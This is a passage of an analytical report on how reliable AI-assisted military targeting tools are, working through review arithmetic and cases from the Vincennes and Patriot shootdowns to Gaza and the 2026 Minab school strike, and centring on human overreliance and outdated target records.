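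One other public accuracy figure is for Raven Sentry, a tool that the US Army used in Afghanistan. It combined news reports, social media posts, commercial imagery and records of past attacks to warn which areas were at risk from insurgents. By October 2020 it was about 70 per cent accurate, similar to human analysts but much faster, according to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*. The figure is of little use for judging targeting systems, because a false warning from Raven Sentry mostly wasted analysts' time. *Raven Sentry*, an article from the US Army War College, explains that the warnings directed analysts' attention to a region and that people made the decisions.

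### What testers and auditors have published since

No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public as of December 2026. The inspectors general of the Pentagon (DoD OIG) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA OIG) finished a joint evaluation of the agency's work on Maven in February 2026, but DoD OIG lists the report as classified, with no redacted version. According to a short public summary in NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the agency had made "significant progress" in bringing Maven into its operations but had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities. The summary gives no error rate, and the evaluation's stated aim was to assess how well the agency had integrated and fielded Maven rather than how often Maven is right. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*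 (2026) describes a review, opened in June, of whether officials had acted on this and earlier reports.

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, assesses whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions. The index of programmes in its latest yearly review, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), does not list Maven. Congress's audit agency found that staff cuts and reorganisation had weakened the test office's oversight of 173 weapon programmes, Legis1 reported. Two members of Congress have asked the defence secretary to justify the cuts and the decision to classify test reports that used to be public, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

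Frequent software changes, like secrecy, make it hard to judge how reliable these systems are. A test result applies to the version tested, and developers may change the software within weeks, or overnight, as they did for Ukraine. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), a manual on testing AI-enabled systems, warns that the rapid pace of changes makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. The 2024 figures have the same limitation. Today's models are probably better, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether the improvement extends to bad weather.

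Officials' recent comments suggest that reliability varies greatly by task. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Damchik, an adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". He gave no numbers for either.

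A 2025 Air Force experiment shows how AI can shift work from writing plans to checking them. Human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all of them would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and in an earlier round the Air Force reported a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than humans made. But even if an officer needed only two minutes to check each plan, checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three.

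### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software makes N target nominations, and a share p of them are right. Reviewers reject a share d of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that survive review is:

N × (1 − p) × (1 − d)

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system. If a system makes 1,000 nominations and 95 per cent are correct, 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of these errors miss 10, and reviewers who catch 40 per cent miss 30.

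Twenty reviewers who each work ten hours can spend an average of 12 minutes on each of 1,000 nominated targets. If nominations rise to 5,000 and the headquarters adds no staff, the average falls to 2.4 minutes.

| Nominations | Precision | Minutes per target | Wrong nominations | Survive if d = 0.8 | Survive if d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 12 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 250 | 50 | 150 |
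| 5,000 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

A higher volume of nominations produces more errors, and if haste makes the reviewers worse, they also catch a smaller share of them. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as the time per target shrinks, five times as many nominations lead to fifteen times as many surviving errors, 150 instead of 10. The headquarters could prevent the fall in d by employing 100 reviewers, which would restore the 12 minutes per target, but 50 errors would still get through. A system with a precision of 0.99 would also help, because its 5,000 nominations would contain no more wrong ones than the original 1,000 did.

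Nobody has published d for a real targeting staff, and results from experiments on automation bias vary widely. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, which would make d about 0.92. Skitka's students followed it 65 per cent of the time, which would make d 0.35. Out of 50 wrong nominations, 4 would get past review at the cadets' rate and about 33 at the students' rate. Neither group's task was much like reviewing a target folder.

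Reports from the field don't supply the missing evidence. According to Kraus, one officer described rapidly approving Maven's conclusions ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), but the labels may have been obvious. On its busiest day supporting Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help pass on 267 targets. Twenty people working ten hours each would have had about 45 minutes of staff time per target, so even a record day need not mean a hasty review. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets doesn't give the review time for Iran either, because staff prepare many target folders before a war begins. Manson argues in Hendrix that the military should disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Those disclosures would help readers judge the quality of review more than further claims about speed would.

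CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. That is plausible if commanders use the time they save for checking, but if they use it to nominate more targets, the middle row of the table is the better guide. Viveros Álvarez is more pessimistic, arguing that even a low error rate would put thousands of civilians at risk at the rate AI can propose targets. A defender of the system could reply that the error rate per strike might still be lower than with human staff alone. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on whether the additional strikes would have happened without the software.

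Maven's 60 per cent is not a suitable value for p in the formula, because analysts correct labels and gather other evidence before they nominate a target. The formula also ignores correct nominations that reviewers reject, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have a d of 1. And it counts a nomination as correct if the target is a real military one, even if the software failed to flag a clinic next door.

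### When the reviewer and the software share a mistake

The formula's most serious weakness is that it uses a single d for every kind of error. A reviewer may catch nearly all the buses labelled as missile launchers, because the picture shows a bus. But if the software and the reviewer consult the same wrong record, d for that error is close to zero, however careful or long the review is. The reviewer compares the nomination with the database, finds that they match, and approves it. The outdated entry behind the strike on the Minab school seems to have been an error of this kind.

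If 10 of the 50 wrong nominations in the earlier illustration come from records that the reviewers also rely on, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the other 40 will miss 8 of those and all 10 of the shared errors, leaving 18. A second reviewer who independently catches 80 per cent of the ordinary errors would cut the 8 to between 1 and 2, but would miss the same 10 because they would check the same records. Even perfect reviewers relying on those records could not get the total below 10. A separate source that exposed 8 of the 10 shared errors would remove about as many errors as the second reviewer.

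Human checks can also miss errors when no AI is involved. Manson tells Hendrix about a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own location, and the missile hit the American operators. Anyone who checked the order against the device would have found that the coordinates matched.

A long list of sources therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. If a map layer, a target folder and a language model's summary all draw on one old database entry, the reviewer has seen the same claim three times. Drone video from that morning doesn't depend on the database, so it could show children in the yard whatever the entry lists. Maven puts many feeds side by side, which could make it easier to compare them. But it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse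 data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). If some of those systems kept their own records, reviewers may now have fewer places to find a discrepancy.

A reviewer's own knowledge can also be an independent source. An Air Force official named Cropsey argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that if the service keeps AI to narrow uses, operators will have a good intuition for what the results should look like and can check the software's work. That probably holds for an experienced planner looking at a flight route, but intuition helps much less when reviewers are looking at a building they have never heard of in a city they have never seen.

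According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to do part of this checking by comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Public maps also contain mistakes, and too many false alarms would use up the reviewers' time. But the maps' makers don't copy them from a military database, so the maps are less likely to contain the same mistakes.

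## What do earlier cases show, from the Vincennes to Gaza?

The best-documented earlier case of overreliance is from 2003, when crews who had learned to trust the Patriot air-defence system's software shot down two friendly aircraft. The crew of the USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake in 1988, when they acted against correct data from their own ship. Unnamed Israeli officers have described checking targets in Gaza in seconds, but commanders seem to have authorised much of what they describe. A student died beside one of the targets of US strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, and the military could not tell whether AI had helped to choose that target.

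The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had to decide within minutes whether to act on what a computer showed them in the sky. Their systems didn't use machine learning, but investigators examined the crews' decisions far more closely than anyone has publicly examined an AI-assisted strike.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also housed military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded data that investigators could compare with the crew's memories. They published the results in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air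 Flight* (1988).

The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily, from about 11,000 feet at a distance of 15 nautical miles to nearly 13,000 when the ship fired. Meanwhile, one operator kept announcing that it was descending, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the altitude increasing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. Crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

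The F-14 label came from another mistake. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner sent only the type of code that civilian aircraft use, and Aegis recorded no other code from it. But one operator also had a separate IFF display, which did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, and left it set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The display probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, whose code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else disputed the label.

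The inquiry's evidence doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' use of the Vincennes case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system supplied a position, a code and an altitude, and people had to work out what the aircraft was. Nor did the air-threat adviser reject the altitude reading, because he trusted his colleagues and never looked at it.

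Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the ship's system. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this report was decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring radio warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

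Naval medical staff suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting evidence to fit an expected event. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that later examinations put more blame on information overload and awkward displays. The captain's large screens could not show altitude, and no indicator showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To work this out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

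*Machine Failing* also describes another reconstruction, which suggests that Aegis did mislead the crew. The system gave the airliner a new track number during its flight, then reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descending plane. The inquiry's timeline partly fits this, since it shows one operator selecting the old number for five seconds while it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away.

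The inquiry recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF display follow the selected aircraft. It also suggested missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners. It recommended no change to the rules of engagement and no disciplinary action. Crist issued one letter of censure, to the air-threat adviser, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

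### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares two automated air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, to show how differently two organisations can use similar tools. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

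The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, so they were very broad.
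- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

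If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot down about four friendly aircraft, even though the software had identified 99.99 per cent of flights correctly.

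The board also found that the main IFF system had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already exposed this problem, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

The second shootdown happened after some units had tried to add a human check. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, they had put their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, so that the system could not fire until a person switched them to ready. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare and not realising that the order would allow a launch. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

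Hawley, an Army psychologist, led the Army's study of how crews had used Patriot and had warned about its automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in blaming automation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board came to similar conclusions. Hawley mostly blames the Army rather than the crews, who did what their training and commanders had encouraged. His earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised developers and users for "blind faith in technology".

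The quickest remedy came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. It still controlled their firing in 2017. The rule weakened the defence against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask permission before one lands. Hawley writes that it in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

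Developers later added a mode called Weapon Safe, in which the system cannot fire at a target until an operator explicitly consents. Unlike the standby arrangement, this mode makes clear to operators what they are agreeing to.

Training changed less. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, but the Army did not make the courses much longer. Units could get better simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method that Hawley's team considered more important. It also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In later tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

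### The missed warning of 7 October 2023

Patriot crews responded to false alarms, but on 7 October 2023 Israel's surveillance systems gave no warning that the army acted on before Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Days later The New York Times, citing unnamed Israeli security officials, reported that the military had relied too heavily on cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns along the fence. Hamas used drones to disable the communications towers that connected this equipment. The officials also said Israeli intelligence had believed intercepted conversations in which Hamas commanders, knowing Israel was listening, suggested they were not preparing for battle.

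Technology was only part of the failure. The same newspaper later reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a superior dismissed the warning. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in February 2025, stressed a long-held belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. As may have happened on the Vincennes, people had good evidence and explained it away. These reports are evidence of overconfidence in sensors and intercepts, but none describes an AI-DSS giving a wrong recommendation.

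### The Gospel and Lavender

In the war that followed, Israel used the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other targets to a human analyst. Its effect on the number of targets is fairly well established, because a named commander has described it. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the unit using the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before that.

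In its review of the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington research group, found a weakness in the Gospel's training data. The data included records of what analysts had judged to be targets, but analysts had discarded the intelligence on what they had rejected. A model trained mostly on targets has few examples from which to learn what a building that is not a target looks like. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

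Lavender, which reportedly lists people rather than buildings, is much more disputed. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian also published these accounts, but it got them from +972, so its report is not independent confirmation.

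According to these officers, Lavender at one point linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list, without requiring them to find out why the software had chosen a person or to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the target was male. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a listed man had gone home, where the army often bombed him along with his family.

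The army reportedly approved this use after it checked a sample of the list and found about 90 per cent of the names correct. The same error rate across all 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 mistakes. That is not an estimate of how many people Israel wrongly killed, because the list kept changing, the army did not attack everyone on it, and nobody outside the military knows how it chose the sample or what it counted as an error. The officers also said that the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior fighter, and on some occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

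A check of the target's sex would almost never catch the most important error, a man wrongly linked to Hamas, because the reviewer would confirm that he was a man and approve the strike. The short review also seems to have been at least partly a choice. The officer who described it handled "dozens" of targets a day, and 60 targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. At five minutes each, they would take one person five hours. Officers had other work, but a headquarters that wanted the longer review could have assigned someone to do it.

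The Israeli military denies most of this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the military had confirmed using AI in Gaza but called the output advisory and said that people made the key decisions. Neither the directives nor the six anonymous accounts show whether officers across the army made the required checks.

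More recent work puts less weight on the software. Kahn and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that early reports of reviewers having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They make this point in a footnote and cite only a 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, so it is not a thorough rebuttal. But it fits a December 2024 report in The New York Times that commanders had issued an order on the first day of the war letting mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

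A commander's choice of threshold can also change the number of errors. Suppose software scores each person on how likely they are to be a fighter. With a high threshold, it might list 10,000 people, 3 per cent of them wrongly, and with a lower one, 37,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly. The number of people wrongly listed would rise from 300 to 3,700 with no change to the software and no new mistake by a reviewer.

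If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, they understood the system well enough and decided to tolerate the deaths. That would not really be overreliance, and training reviewers to resist automation bias would do little to change it. Commanders would have relied on the system too much if the true error rate was much higher than the sample suggested, or if they kept using an old figure after conditions in Gaza had changed. The published evidence is not enough to tell which happened.

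In 2026, Haaretz reported on internal military documents it had obtained about a different technology, Server in the Sky. This software runs aboard Israeli drones, detects and classifies targets, and decides whether to pass the information to headquarters or to forces on the ground. The newspaper said drones with these capabilities flew extensively over Gaza. The documents support the claim that Israel automated part of its search for targets better than anonymous accounts do, but they don't resolve the dispute over how long people spent reviewing Lavender's list or how often the list was wrong.

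### The strikes in Iraq and Syria, February 2024

On 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. This was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged using such algorithms to find targets for particular strikes, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Independent.

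One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, his family said. The Pentagon sent the family a letter of condolence in January 2025. That summer it acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes, and Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi.

When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. The second statement greatly weakens the first. The investigation may also have found no indication of AI because investigators did not check for it. Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and says they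 have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

Even if Maven flagged the car, that would not prove the software caused al-Rawi's death. The analysts may have been right about the car, and the mistake may have been a failure to notice someone standing beside it. Whether that was overreliance would depend on who or what was supposed to check for bystanders, which the military has not disclosed.

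"AI-assisted" can also mean several things. A vision model might have found the car first, or analysts might have found it themselves and then used Maven to look at the images or choose an aircraft. Officials could truthfully say both that AI supported a night of strikes and that it did not select a particular target. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that outsiders often struggle to establish even which technologies a system contains, and that its precise role in a particular use of force is difficult to identify without privileged access.

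The military's spokesperson could not answer the question in this case either. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. Such a label would help investigators only if it stayed with the information when analysts copied it into a target folder and remained in the strike's records.

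## What went wrong at Minab, and was it overreliance?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US targeting records still listed the building as military, although an analyst had noticed in 2019 that it seemed to have become a school. Officials have told several news organisations that the military relied on the old record without checking it, so overreliance on bad data is fairly well supported. The claim that staff also relied too much on AI comes mainly from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The Pentagon has not published the findings that could confirm or refute it.

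### How the school stayed on the target list

The school shared a block with a Revolutionary Guard navy base and stood on land that had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that, besides building the fence between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians had removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

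The school was one of more than 30 with the same name that serve families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, though local children attended too. The news agency AP (2026) found that it taught boys and girls in separate rooms, although many reports call it a girls' school.

US records did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave US Central Command data with a code that labelled the building a military target, according to people who had heard the inquiry's preliminary findings. Officers there then used this data to create the coordinates for the strike. The missile therefore seems to have hit the intended building, and the mistake was in identifying it as a military target.

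Twenty-five US senators (2026) cited press reports that an intelligence analyst noted in 2019 that the naval facility appeared to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database officers use to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. Its automated replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, so the outdated Minab record was probably not unusual.

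Accounts differ on how widely the analyst's observation was shared. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. But a US official told AP that the discovery never became widely known across the agencies and that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. If the official is right, no warning about a school reached Central Command for anyone there to dismiss.

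Staff reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without correcting the database. The images they used were reportedly seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were already there. Newer images would have helped, but staff might have caught the error by looking closely at the ones they had.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Commanders did reportedly receive a more general warning. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officers were warned in messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

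According to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The sources believed this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The alerts were about the age of the data and did not mention a school. An officer who sees the same alert on hundreds of targets may come to treat it as routine, especially as most old records of military bases are probably still right. If, for example, 300 targets carried the alert and 2 per cent of those records were wrong, six targets would be mistakes, and officers could identify them only by re-vetting.

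There may have been time to re-vet the targets. If each of 1,000 targets needed an hour, 50 analysts could have finished in two ten-hour days. The work may have been slower in practice, and Central Command may not have settled its list until late. But the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, which makes it harder to believe that there was no time.

It is also not publicly known whether Central Command ordered vetting, the optional check with the intelligence agencies, though The Decoder reported that the command reviewed its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Either way, intelligence officers are supposed to update old Defense Intelligence Agency data with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,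 The New York Times reported.

### Maven's recommendation and the missing review

A Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts and now took minutes.

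On this account, the school was already mislabeled when Maven recommended it, so Maven did not misidentify it as a barracks from an image. But "recommended" could mean several things. Maven might have picked the building out of a large database, or moved a target that planners had already chosen up or down a list. In the first case the software contributed to the decision to attack the building at all, whereas in the second it affected only when the attack would happen.

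The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. No published account links Claude specifically to the choice of the school.

Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. A former Pentagon official told AP much the same. Such a review might have caught the mistake, depending on what the specialists consulted. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that the no-strike list of protected sites was well known to be out of date, and that the cuts stopped efforts to update it. A specialist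 who only compared the target with that list could easily have approved the target.

Public sources had better information about the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, so a specialist who searched the internet would probably have discovered it too.

### The strike and the death toll

AP reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Staff heard that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at around 9:40 and started calling parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father who lived nearby fetched his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after driving off.

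The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed. AP could not establish how many munitions struck the school, but a UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles. A video that The New York Times verified shows a Tomahawk missile striking the base next door that day, and only the United States used Tomahawks in the war.

Sources differ on the number of dead. Airwars made the most thorough public count, spending months on open sources and identifying 157 of the dead by name. They included 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168 and the number of injured between 95 and 111. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' early total as 168 people. Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America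 of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports a toll of 156 from Minab's prosecutor.

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | AP | 157 named, up to 168 in all | 123 named |
| UN mission | EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | Shalev | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian authorities, March | Amnesty International | 168 | "at least 110" |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 182 | 168 |
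| Press reports | US senators | at least 175 | about 120 |

The claim of 168 dead children is probably a mistake. AP and Amnesty International both give 168 as Iran's total for everyone killed, so someone seems to have mistaken the total for the number of children and then added 14 adults. The authorities' "at least 110" doesn't fit their own breakdown, which lists 66 boys and 54 girls, or 120 children. The UN mission's numbers match those of Airwars exactly and may come from the same list rather than a separate count.

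### The unpublished inquiry

The military knew within about a week that it had probably hit a school. By then analysts had finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target. CNN's sources said the findings pointed to US responsibility. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant images and intelligence, but nobody had ordered that review by early July.

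CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon's separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said they could have.

The sources also said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned from their interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If so, the people using the same records and software could not learn from the mistake. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, who saw a bigger risk in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than in whether a human or a machine decides. An armed force can't match its trust in a system to the system's accuracy unless it finds out when the system was wrong.

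An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first report in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Also in June, President Trump said he did not think the United States had carried out the strike, but in July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operations less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

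Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings:

- In March, more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes on Iran, and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the school strike as a war crime.
- On 13 July, 25 senators asked for the complete report, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent a repetition and a briefing, all within a week.
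- On 24 July, Kaine asked what procedures analysts have for raising doubts about a target, and why the school stayed on the list for years.
- On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date.

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also told AP that Congress had not received enough information. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November. The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early December either.

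The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in its strikes on Minab and Lamerd. The two strikes, which took place on the same day, killed at least 178 civilians, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

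Press accounts differ on which crime the mission's report identified. EconoTimes quotes a finding that the US made "a civilian object the object of an attack", while Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes one of "launching an indiscriminate attack". Anzalone adds that the mission thought the United States had aimed at the school building on purpose, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. An outdated record could still explain the strike, because officers can deliberately aim at a building and be wrong about what it is. In that case, the dispute over precautions is about whether they did enough to check what the building was. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed they had not.

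### Human error, missing safeguards or too much trust?

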